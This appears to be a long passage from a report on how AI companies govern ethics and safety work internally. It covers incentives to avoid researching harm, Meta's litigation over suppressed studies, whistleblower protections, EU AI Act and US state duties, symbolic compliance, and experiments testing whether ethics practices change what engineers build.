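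The amounts at stake for top executives were modest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and the board roughly halved it to $5.2 million, but his total pay rose to $79.1 million, mostly in shares. The new pay rules didn't end serious failures, since hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, but it's impossible to tell from one attack whether the rules made failures rarer. Security is easier to reward than human impact, because a company can count unrepaired flaws and missed deadlines.

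Evidence from other fields is mixed. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor reported in 2019 that large American companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals later started more such projects and cut their emissions. Companies choose whether to adopt these goals, so some may have been about to improve anyway. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita argued in 2022 that such goals usually cover a narrow part of what matters to employees, customers and communities, and that outsiders can rarely check whether executives met them.

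Facebook tried something similar with ordinary staff. CNBC reported in February 2019 that their bonuses would depend partly on progress on major social issues. Fourteen months later, Zuckerberg was still reluctant to improve the News Feed at the expense of "meaningful social interactions". A bonus criterion is unlikely to change a decision that the chief executive makes on other grounds.

Ethics work also takes time and money, so protecting both would help. Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* asked whether anyone would pay to relabel faulty data or give staff time for a fairness evaluation. Without a separate budget, they had to persuade product teams to pay for checks that might delay those teams' launches. But a budget helps only if the company honours it. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its team on controlling very capable AI, but Fortune reported in 2024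 that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

Customers can push a company to act on findings or to ignore them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Business customers are better placed to demand evidence, since they can refuse to sign a contract until they see test results. But they will mostly ask about harms that could cost them money. A retailer will want to know whether a hiring filter might get it sued, but has less reason to ask how long rejected applicants stay out of work.

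A start-up with eight weeks of cash left can't easily spend six of them on a repair. Investors could change this by making tests a condition of funding and paying for the extra time. Such conditions are a sensible idea, but there is little evidence so far that they work. At present, investors may do the opposite. A consultant interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that their money lets companies release harmful products that nobody particularly needs.

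### The incentive not to know

A finding that somebody writes down can become evidence in court. This affects whether a company looks for harm at all.

| What the company does | If the product is harmless | If the product does harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Studies the effects and repairs any harm** | Pays for the study | Pays for the study and the repair, but has a good defence |
| **Studies the effects and carries on** | Pays for the study | Keeps the profit for now, but its own records show that it knew |
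| **Doesn't study the effects** | Saves the cost | Keeps the profit for now, and opponents must prove that it should have known |

A company that doubts it would act on bad news has a reason to avoid finding any, because a legal claim is harder to prove if the company didn't know about the danger. Ignorance is only a partial defence, since courts can also hold a company liable for dangers it should have discovered.

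The best-documented example comes from recent lawsuits against Meta. In 2020, its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). A court filing by American school districts alleges that Meta then called off further work and didn't publish the result.

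A Meta spokesman said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Any study of this kind may be flawed, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better may say that they do. But that is a reason to run a better study. The result was also plausible, since the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in an independent experiment, published in 2020, that leaving Facebook for four weeks slightly improved people's well-being.

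In October 2025, the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* dealt with four documents from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. In them, Meta researchers described advice from the company's lawyers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research. Two of the documents mentioned advice to take out material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it.

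Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not keep these documents confidential. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. Probable cause is a low standard, and she stressed that she had not decided whether Meta committed a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

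Two California courts sided with Meta over the same documents in January 2026. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports the ruling of one of them, a federal court. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which supports Meta, explains that this court saw sworn statements from employees and found that the versions from before and after the legal advice both still existed. Washington's appeal court nevertheless declined in July to overturn Judge Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

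The second California ruling may matter more to AI companies. According to the brief, the court held that lawyers' advice about what to study next, how to describe the results and whether to publish them stays confidential, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. If no law requires a company to run a study, it can therefore drop the study on legal advice before there are any findings to destroy, and the public may never learn why.

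### Verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026, Meta lost jury trials in New Mexico and Los Angeles within two days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child. Both companies said they would appeal. Meta argued that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to NPR's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026).

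That summer, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told a Tennessee jury that the company had restricted access to one of its largest studies of young users' harmful experiences, even among its own staff (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). A senior Meta analyst testified that the company shouldn't publish user research because an earlier leak had shown that people would misinterpret it (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). In August, Béjar told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that the company had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (ABC News, 2026, *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids*).

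Meta settled the Oakland case on August 26, about a week into the trial, agreeing to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to resolve claims by 47 states. *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026) put the basic payment at more than $12 billion. The rest depends largely on whether its rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make payments of their own (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta said it was "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens".

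Even the full $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The required product changes may matter more. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and a ban on showing them how many likes a post has. An independent auditor will also be able to take concerns to the states' attorneys general, which would make bad findings harder to hide. The agreement needed a judge's approval and ended the trial before the jury could decide whether the states' claims were true.

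The states accused Meta of promoting its products despite research that showed harm and of misleading the public, not of doing the research. The Knight-Georgetown Institute compared internal documents from the lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok file in the EU, and found a consistent gap between what the companies knew and what they told the public. A company that fixes the problems it finds and reports them honestly has much less to fear from its own records.

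Executives may still conclude that they should do less research into their products' effects. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, notes that Facebook first hired social scientists partly to show that it took its effects seriously, and that their work can now become a liability. Eberly, in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, expects the legal risk to make some AI companies less willing to fund such research. AI companies may be even more exposed to liability than social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* argues that a chatbot's developer probably can't claim to be a neutral host for other people's words, because its own model produces the output.

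### Should the law protect internal research?

In the United States, a 2005 law generally prevents plaintiffs from using the safety reports that hospitals prepare for approved patient safety organisations, although they can still use ordinary medical records. A law for AI could similarly keep a company's study of a harm out of court, but only if the company promptly gave the study to a regulator and repaired the harm by a deadline.

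Companies might use the protection to hide what they know. The public learned about Project Mercury only because Meta had to hand over documents in a lawsuit, and a broad protection could have kept those documents secret. Even a narrow protection would leave companies with a commercial reason not to do the research, since a bad result may require an expensive fix. It might encourage companies that already want to do research, but a legal duty to run certain studies would do more to change the behaviour of those that don't.

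Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a campaign for a different protection, a "safe harbor" for outsiders who test AI systems. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting it in 2024. The protection would make it safer for outsiders to look for harm, but it wouldn't stop a company's lawyers from cancelling an internal study.

### Speaking up

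When a company ignores a finding, the last safeguard is an employee who escalates it. An internal reporting channel should lead to someone outside the product team's chain of command, because a product manager can easily suppress a complaint about their own launch. The employee should also get an answer by a set date, since otherwise the company can let a complaint lapse without anyone rejecting it.

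American law mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. California forbids employers to punish staff for reporting legal violations to a government agency or within the company, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. This protection could help someone who reports illegal discrimination by a hiring filter, but it does much less for someone who warns that a chatbot makes people lonelier, since that may not be illegal.

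California's 2025 law SB 53 added whistleblower protections for employees who assess or manage the gravest safety risks at the most advanced AI developers. The protections mostly concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" threat to national security, public health or public safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* calls it the strongest proposal so far. It is uncertain whether mass emotional dependence on a chatbot would count as a threat to public health.

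Money can also keep people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. At a fast-growing AI company, an employee's shares can be worth far more than their salary, so even a threat the company never carries out could stop them from speaking up.

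The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026. OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said talking to METR was the job.

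Both accounts could be partly true, because someone with a sincere safety concern can still break a confidentiality rule. AI companies have good reasons for such rules, since a careless disclosure could help an attacker. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed.

The dismissals may influence other employees whichever account is right. In a letter also reported by the Associated Press, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee deciding whether to tell an evaluator something awkward now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a similar dispute. Any AI company could make staff less afraid to speak by agreeing with its evaluators in writing, before each evaluation, on what staff may tell them without permission. Somebody outside management could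 then decide whether a disclosure broke the agreement.

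## Legal duties and standards: what they require inside a company

A company can quietly drop a voluntary study or review, but it risks fines and lawsuits for dropping one the law requires. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, probably has the most detailed requirements for companies' internal work. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or lending and those that keep products like medical devices safe.

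Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A few fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. If the retailer with the hiring filter operated in the EU, it would be both, because it built the filter and its recruiters use it.

### Three duties under the AI Act

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then evaluate them, including risks from foreseeable misuse. After release, it must add what it learns from monitoring the system to this evaluation. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, and use safeguards, warnings and training for the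 rest.

The provider must also judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act doesn't define "acceptable". It does require the provider to test the system before release against metrics defined in advance (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The retailer would therefore have to decide how to measure the gap in pass rates, and what result would count as a failure, before it saw the ratio of 0.70.

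Article 17 requires a quality management system, a set of written procedures covering areas such as design, testing, data, incident reports and record-keeping. The system must include an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A provider must therefore make clear who is responsible for this work, but it can choose someone who has no power to delay a release.

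Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the assessment's six parts: how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

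The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary retailer is exempt, even though its filter affects people's chances of getting a job. Its applicants would have to rely mainly on the retailer's work under Article 9.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | What the authority receives |
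|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk management (Article 9)** | Provider | Throughout the system's life, with tests before release | Documents, if it asks for them |
| **Quality management (Article 17)** | Provider | Before release and afterwards | Documents, if it asks; for some systems an outside assessor also examines the procedures |
| **Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27)** | Public bodies and certain private deployers | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | The results, on a completed template |

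The provider of a hiring system checks its own compliance. It must register the system in an EU database and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but authorities normally see its risk file only if they request it. Whether Article 9 changes what companies do therefore depends partly on how often authorities request these files.

The Act also covers contracts between firms in an AI supply chain. The retailer and the supplier of its language model would have to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. A 2026 amendment made breaching this duty punishable by a fine.

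### The new dates

None of these three duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit software, now have until December 2, 2027. AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product has until August 2, 2028. The EU postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

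Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could release a hiring filter in November 2027 and avoid the new duties until it significantly changed the design. Most AI products change too often for the exemption to last, but it gives the company a reason to postpone a major redesign, including one that would make the filter fairer.

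The Omnibus also made it easier to test AI systems for bias. A company can't compare error rates by ethnicity without knowing people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when no other data would do. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but didn't require the newly covered companies to look for bias. Those that use the data must meet strict conditions, including deleting it afterwards.

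### State laws in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, which also protects some AI whistleblowers, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It places the most duties on companies that develop the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks and how they govern this work internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company.

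SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, unlike a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its framework. The law doesn't set a level of risk that would block a release, and a company can still weaken its framework, as Anthropic did when it replaced its general commitment to pause. But the company must publish a significant change within 30 days and give its reasons.

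California's SB 243, which took effect on the same day, deals with a more ordinary use of AI, that of companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The count will show whether operators are using the procedure, but not whether the users they referred got help.

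Colorado has moved away from regulating internal practice. Its 2024 law would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to run a risk management programme and complete yearly impact assessments. Lawmakers first postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. The retailer would no longer have to write an assessment for Colorado, but it would have to explain rejections to applicants. This could still lead to internal work, because someone at the company would need to understand how the filter reached a rejection to explain it.

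### What a framework or certificate shows

Companies also follow voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies can adopt as much of the framework as they like, and NIST doesn't inspect or certify them. Deng and colleagues found studies of firms that had built the framework into their own procedures.

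ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, describes a management system for AI, including policies, roles, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can hire a certification body to check whether it meets the standard. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) compares it to ISO 9001, under which a factory can have its quality procedures certified, even though the standard doesn't specify what any product must do.

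| | AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is it compulsory?** | Yes, once the duties apply | No, unless a contract or law refers to it | No, unless a contract or law refers to it |
| **What does it cover?** | Mainly each high-risk system | Whatever the company chooses | The organisation, or the part it puts forward |
| **Who checks?** | The provider, an authority and sometimes an outside assessor | Nobody has to | A certification body that the company pays |

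An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that a company's procedures met the standard. It gives a customer some reason to believe that the company keeps records and has assigned responsibilities. It doesn't show that a particular hiring filter treats applicants fairly, or that a reviewer has ever stopped a release. Certification also isn't enough for compliance with the AI Act's high-risk rules, because the EU hasn't recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for that purpose.

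European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for Article 17, called prEN 18286. Once the EU formally recognises it, companies that follow it will have a "presumption of conformity" with the requirements it covers, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. This means authorities will assume that a company complies unless they have evidence that it doesn't.

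### How procedures come to count as compliance

A presumption of this kind is useful because companies need to know what a vague law requires. But it can also lead authorities and courts to accept a procedure without asking whether it works. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this happened with American anti-discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out what employers had to do to comply. Edelman reported in 1992 that employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These signalled that the employer took the law seriously, but managers could often hire and promote much as before.

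Companies helped define what the law required of them. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended the same policies to one employer after another, until they seemed standard for any responsible employer. When employees sued, employers' lawyers pointed to these policies as evidence of fair treatment. A judge can read a policy in an afternoon, but reconstructing years of promotion decisions is slow and uncertain. Judges increasingly took the policies as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law, which gave other employers a reason to adopt them.

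In 2011, Edelman and colleagues tested this account on a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to defer to such structures without checking whether they were adequate. The study can't show how often judges were wrong to defer, because some of the procedures probably did prevent discrimination. Edelman also recognised that an office set up for appearances can gain real influence if the people who run it believe in its purpose.

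The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in technology companies' privacy programmes. As Ahlawat and colleagues summarise his work, companies limited privacy staff's involvement with products, and extensive documentation took the place of strong protection. Waldman concluded that privacy staff's work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests".

Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged the programme effective for the two years up to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. In this case the regulator looked beyond these assessments and investigated, and Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion.

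### Is this happening with AI?

Deng and colleagues reviewed a small number of studies from finance, personnel management and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already apply. This early evidence suggests that companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders can't tell how many of those without a report broke it. Companies may skip even symbolic compliance when a law is this easy to avoid.

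In AI cases, courts have hardly had time to take the final step in Edelman's account, which is to accept the procedure as proof of care. But lawmakers have started to write something like it into statutes. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if the company substantially follows NIST's guidance or a similar framework. This rewards companies for looking for problems, which fear of lawsuits otherwise discourages. It could also protect a company whose review is mostly a formality, unless courts check what the review found and what the company did about it.

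### Fourteen requirements in ninety minutes

*Engaged AI Governance* gives an unusually close view of how developers react to these rules, because Simon Jarvers studied the start-up where he was the AI governance officer. The company makes training and work-support software for industry. It had about ten people in development and related roles, and already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its products weren't high-risk, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones were.

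Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos turned the parts of the AI Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. In November 2025, seven engineers and a product owner at one company spent 90 minutes discussing them, the most time its leaders would pay for. Working in three groups, they wrote down what they already did and what they could add. Everyone then placed the ideas on a chart by impact and effort. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos surveyed the participants before and after, turned the ideas into tasks in the company's ordinary project software, and followed up on three of them over eight weeks.

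Some requirements matched what the developers already wanted. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the team needed better logs to investigate customers' complaints, so it installed one tool for both. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said. The product already met other requirements, such as telling people they are dealing with AI, so the team only had to document that it did.

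The developers saw little point in the rest. They said technical documentation had "negligible" benefit apart from compliance. They rated formal risk management high effort and low impact, the part of the chart that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos labelled the "Money Pit". The developers said they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code, and thought the formal process mainly served auditors.

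This result is worrying because risk management under Article 9 is the closest thing in the Act to human-impact analysis. Developers debug code to find faults in the software, but a hiring filter can work as designed and still shut out suitable people. The risk file can also help people the developers never meet, such as a rejected applicant, because a regulator investigating the applicant's complaint will need it.

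The workshop improved some attitudes. One participant now saw governance "less like a necessary evil", and others were surprised by how much the law had in common with their own goals. Seven of the eight still agreed that the requirements compete with product improvements for time and money. The study covers one small, willing company, and the participants were answering a colleague who wanted the workshop to succeed. It shows that a team can connect some legal duties to its own work in an afternoon, but not that the connection lasts or makes anyone safer.

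The start-up had its certificate, but its developers were evidently still unfamiliar with the Act's requirements for products. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos write that until the workshop, AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that colleagues rarely used.

### What companies do before a law applies

The start-up was spending time on rules that applied to no one yet and might never apply to its products. Many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe the same effect on a larger scale. Companies that expected regulation wrote internal policies, set aside money and created specialist roles. Employees used the prospect of the AI Act to win support from leaders who might have ignored an ethical argument.

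Privacy law also seems to have had a lasting influence. European practitioners were more aware of responsible AI than others, and they often said they first learned about it through the EU's data protection law of 2018. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. The law probably had some effect on the difference between countries, though culture could explain part of it, since German interviewees also mentioned their country's tradition of works councils.

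Edelman would also have expected the new roles and policies, because she argues that companies respond to a vague law by building visible structures. The evidence on expected regulation therefore fits both the hopeful and the sceptical view, since it shows that companies build capacity when they expect a law but not how they use that capacity. Still, a company with a trained risk specialist is better able to act on a problem than one without.

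If expected rules help ethics staff get funding, postponing the rules probably makes funding harder to get. A manager who approved a new post in 2025 to meet an August 2026 deadline could reasonably ask whether the post can wait until 2027. No study has yet measured whether the Omnibus had this effect.

### Requiring documents or requiring reasons

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of symbolic compliance by changing what they require companies to write. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies should have to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified, and that this may work better than a rigid template. In the earlier example, the retailer repaired its filter, but 500 fewer people from group B than from group A still passed. The two kinds of rule would lead to different records:

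| | Rule that requires a document | Rule that requires a reasoned decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk** | "Some groups may pass less often" | "In the second test, 3,000 people from group A passed and 2,500 from group B" |
| **The response** | "We will train recruiters and monitor results" | "Recruiters will read 1,000 rejected applications a month; we decided against passing more people because recruiters can't read them all" |
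| **The decision** | A signature confirming that the form is complete | A named executive accepts the remaining gap for three months and says what result would end the trial |
| **What an authority can check** | Whether the company filled in every section | Whether the reasons make sense and the company did what it promised |

Article 27 of the AI Act mostly requires a deployer to describe its use of the system and the risks involved. A deployer could complete all six parts without explaining why the benefits justify the risk. Article 9 comes closer to requiring a decision, because the provider has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An authority could make that judgement more meaningful by asking which alternatives the provider rejected and why.

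Requiring documents has practical advantages, though. A small authority can check thousands of forms for missing answers, but it needs experts to judge whether a company's reasons are good. A start-up can fill in a template without hiring a lawyer. Requiring reasons also has limits. Companies can produce stock reasons as easily as stock descriptions, and a duty to study harm may not prevent it. In American environmental law, for example, the Supreme Court held in 1989 that an agency may go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly studied the environmental effects.

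A sensible compromise would be to ask companies for a short form in most cases and a reasoned decision only when a system could seriously affect someone's health, income or liberty. A year later, authorities could pick some of those decisions at random and compare what the company predicted with what happened. The retailer would have to show how many of the 1,000 applications its recruiters read each month, and how many of those applicants they interviewed.

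## What has been measured: do these practices change products?

An authority can confirm that a company kept its promises without learning whether anyone is better off. Suppose the retailer introduces a review gate, and complaints about its hiring filter fall by a third over the next year. The cause may be the gate, a drop in applicants, or a switch to a better language model. To find out, someone has to compare products built with the gate to similar products built without it, ideally choosing at random which teams use it.

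Most studies of ethics practices have no comparison group, and they ask engineers what they would do about an ethical problem or watch whether they notice one. Both are fairly easy to do. Testing the software those engineers build takes more work, and following the people it affects takes longest.

Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments among their 161 studies and don't name them. At least three works in their bibliography assigned participants at random, so they may have used a narrower definition of a controlled experiment. One of the three is the Farsight experiment, which counted the harms that Google employees could list. In 2024, Glen Berman, Nitesh Goyal and Michael Madaio analysed 37 publications on evaluating responsible-AI tools. They found that in most evaluations, researchers examined whether a tool was easy to use and paid little attention to whether it changed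 what developers built.

### An experiment that tested the software

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built, which is closer to the right test. They recruited about 400 machine learning engineers, mostly from a university bootcamp where the task was graded homework, plus 60 freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found in a job application. The researchers ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

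The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. The first got training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not a representative sample. The second got data without this flaw. The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the flawed data, the same reminder, and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data. The researchers also varied the engineers' incentives to do well.

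The flawed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when they had good data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making the errors vary less. If a program scores women five points too low on average, reducing that variation doesn't change the average.

Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias. Most didn't follow its advice, though, and this group's programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. Deng and colleagues describe similar trouble with fairness tools in industry. In one study, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although a program can often infer sex from other columns.

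Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. But programs by different men tended to make the same errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program gave better results than averaging those of two men's programs.

For a company building a hiring tool, these results suggest that paying for better data may help more than telling engineers to be careful. They are weaker evidence about review gates or assessments, because the engineers worked alone on an assigned task, with no product manager to persuade and nobody who could refuse to release the result.

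### Reading a code, noticing a problem, intending to fix it

Companies and professional bodies often hope that a written code of ethics will change how people behave. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, which they showed them in a short version.

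Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had described online. Seeing the code of ethics made no significant difference in any of them. In one situation, which resembled Volkswagen's emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would write software to cheat the test, as did 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, an experiment with about 50 people per group can reliably detect only a difference of about 27 percentage points or more on a question like this. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, and they tested the effect of reading a code, which is a weaker intervention than working for a company that enforces one. Earlier experiments in other fields gave mixed results, but several found that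 people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. News of real consequences may have influenced them more than a list of principles. But students weren't assigned to follow the news, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

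A document about a particular dataset might work better than a general code. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested datasheets, which describe where training data came from. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers 171 photographs and asked how they would build a face recognition system to identify repeat thieves at a chain of jewellery stores. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, and all 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes.

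Seven of those 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the other 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a fifth of the time. The datasheet also included part of the answer, namely that the photographs came from a mostly white and male website and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. One engineer never read the datasheet and didn't mention a problem even when Boyd asked directly.

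The engineers also disagreed about what to do. One thought a false match could put an innocent customer's life at risk over a $500 ring. Another wanted the system to accept more false matches, because missing a thief would cost the store more than a false match would. A datasheet can reveal such a disagreement, but someone with authority still has to settle it.

*'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested whether a sense of responsibility affects programmers' intentions. The researchers randomly assigned 263 US programmers to read one of two accounts of technology. In one, people control where technology goes and are responsible for it, while in the other it develops beyond their control. Programmers who read the first account were more willing to correct bias in AI. The difference appeared mainly among those more comfortable with inequality between groups,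 since the others were willing whichever account they read.

The experiment compared the two accounts with each other, so part of the gap could come from the second account making people feel less responsible. That effect would still matter to a company whose managers often tell staff that the technology is inevitable. But the programmers had no deadline and nothing to lose by promising to fix a bias.

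### Studies inside companies

Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which checks whether an organisation's use of AI fits its principles. In their 2022 account, the company struggled mostly with ordinary management problems, such as applying common standards across a decentralised business, deciding what the audit should cover, persuading staff to change how they worked, and measuring results. The study shows that a large company can carry out such an audit and where it is likely to have difficulty. The researchers had no unaudited part of the company for comparison, so the study can't show that the audit improved any AI system.

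More recent studies have similar gaps. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's AI Act workshop at a start-up had no second team for comparison. The 2025 Privy experiment assigned practitioners at random, but its experts judged written privacy assessments rather than products.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 people in 43 countries about their work with AI for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025). Familiarity with government initiatives, particularly the AI Act, was the best predictor of familiarity with ethical principles. People may learn about ethics through regulation, or those who care about ethics may read about both. Because the survey covers what respondents know and say they do, it can't show whether anyone's product is safer.

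No published study appears to have randomly assigned product teams to use an impact assessment or review gate and then compared their products with other teams'. The follow-up to *Gender Shades* compared products before and after, but it tested the effect of public pressure from outsiders rather than companies' internal practices. The interview studies explain why findings get ignored but don't measure how often a practice prevents harm.

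### Lessons from diversity programmes

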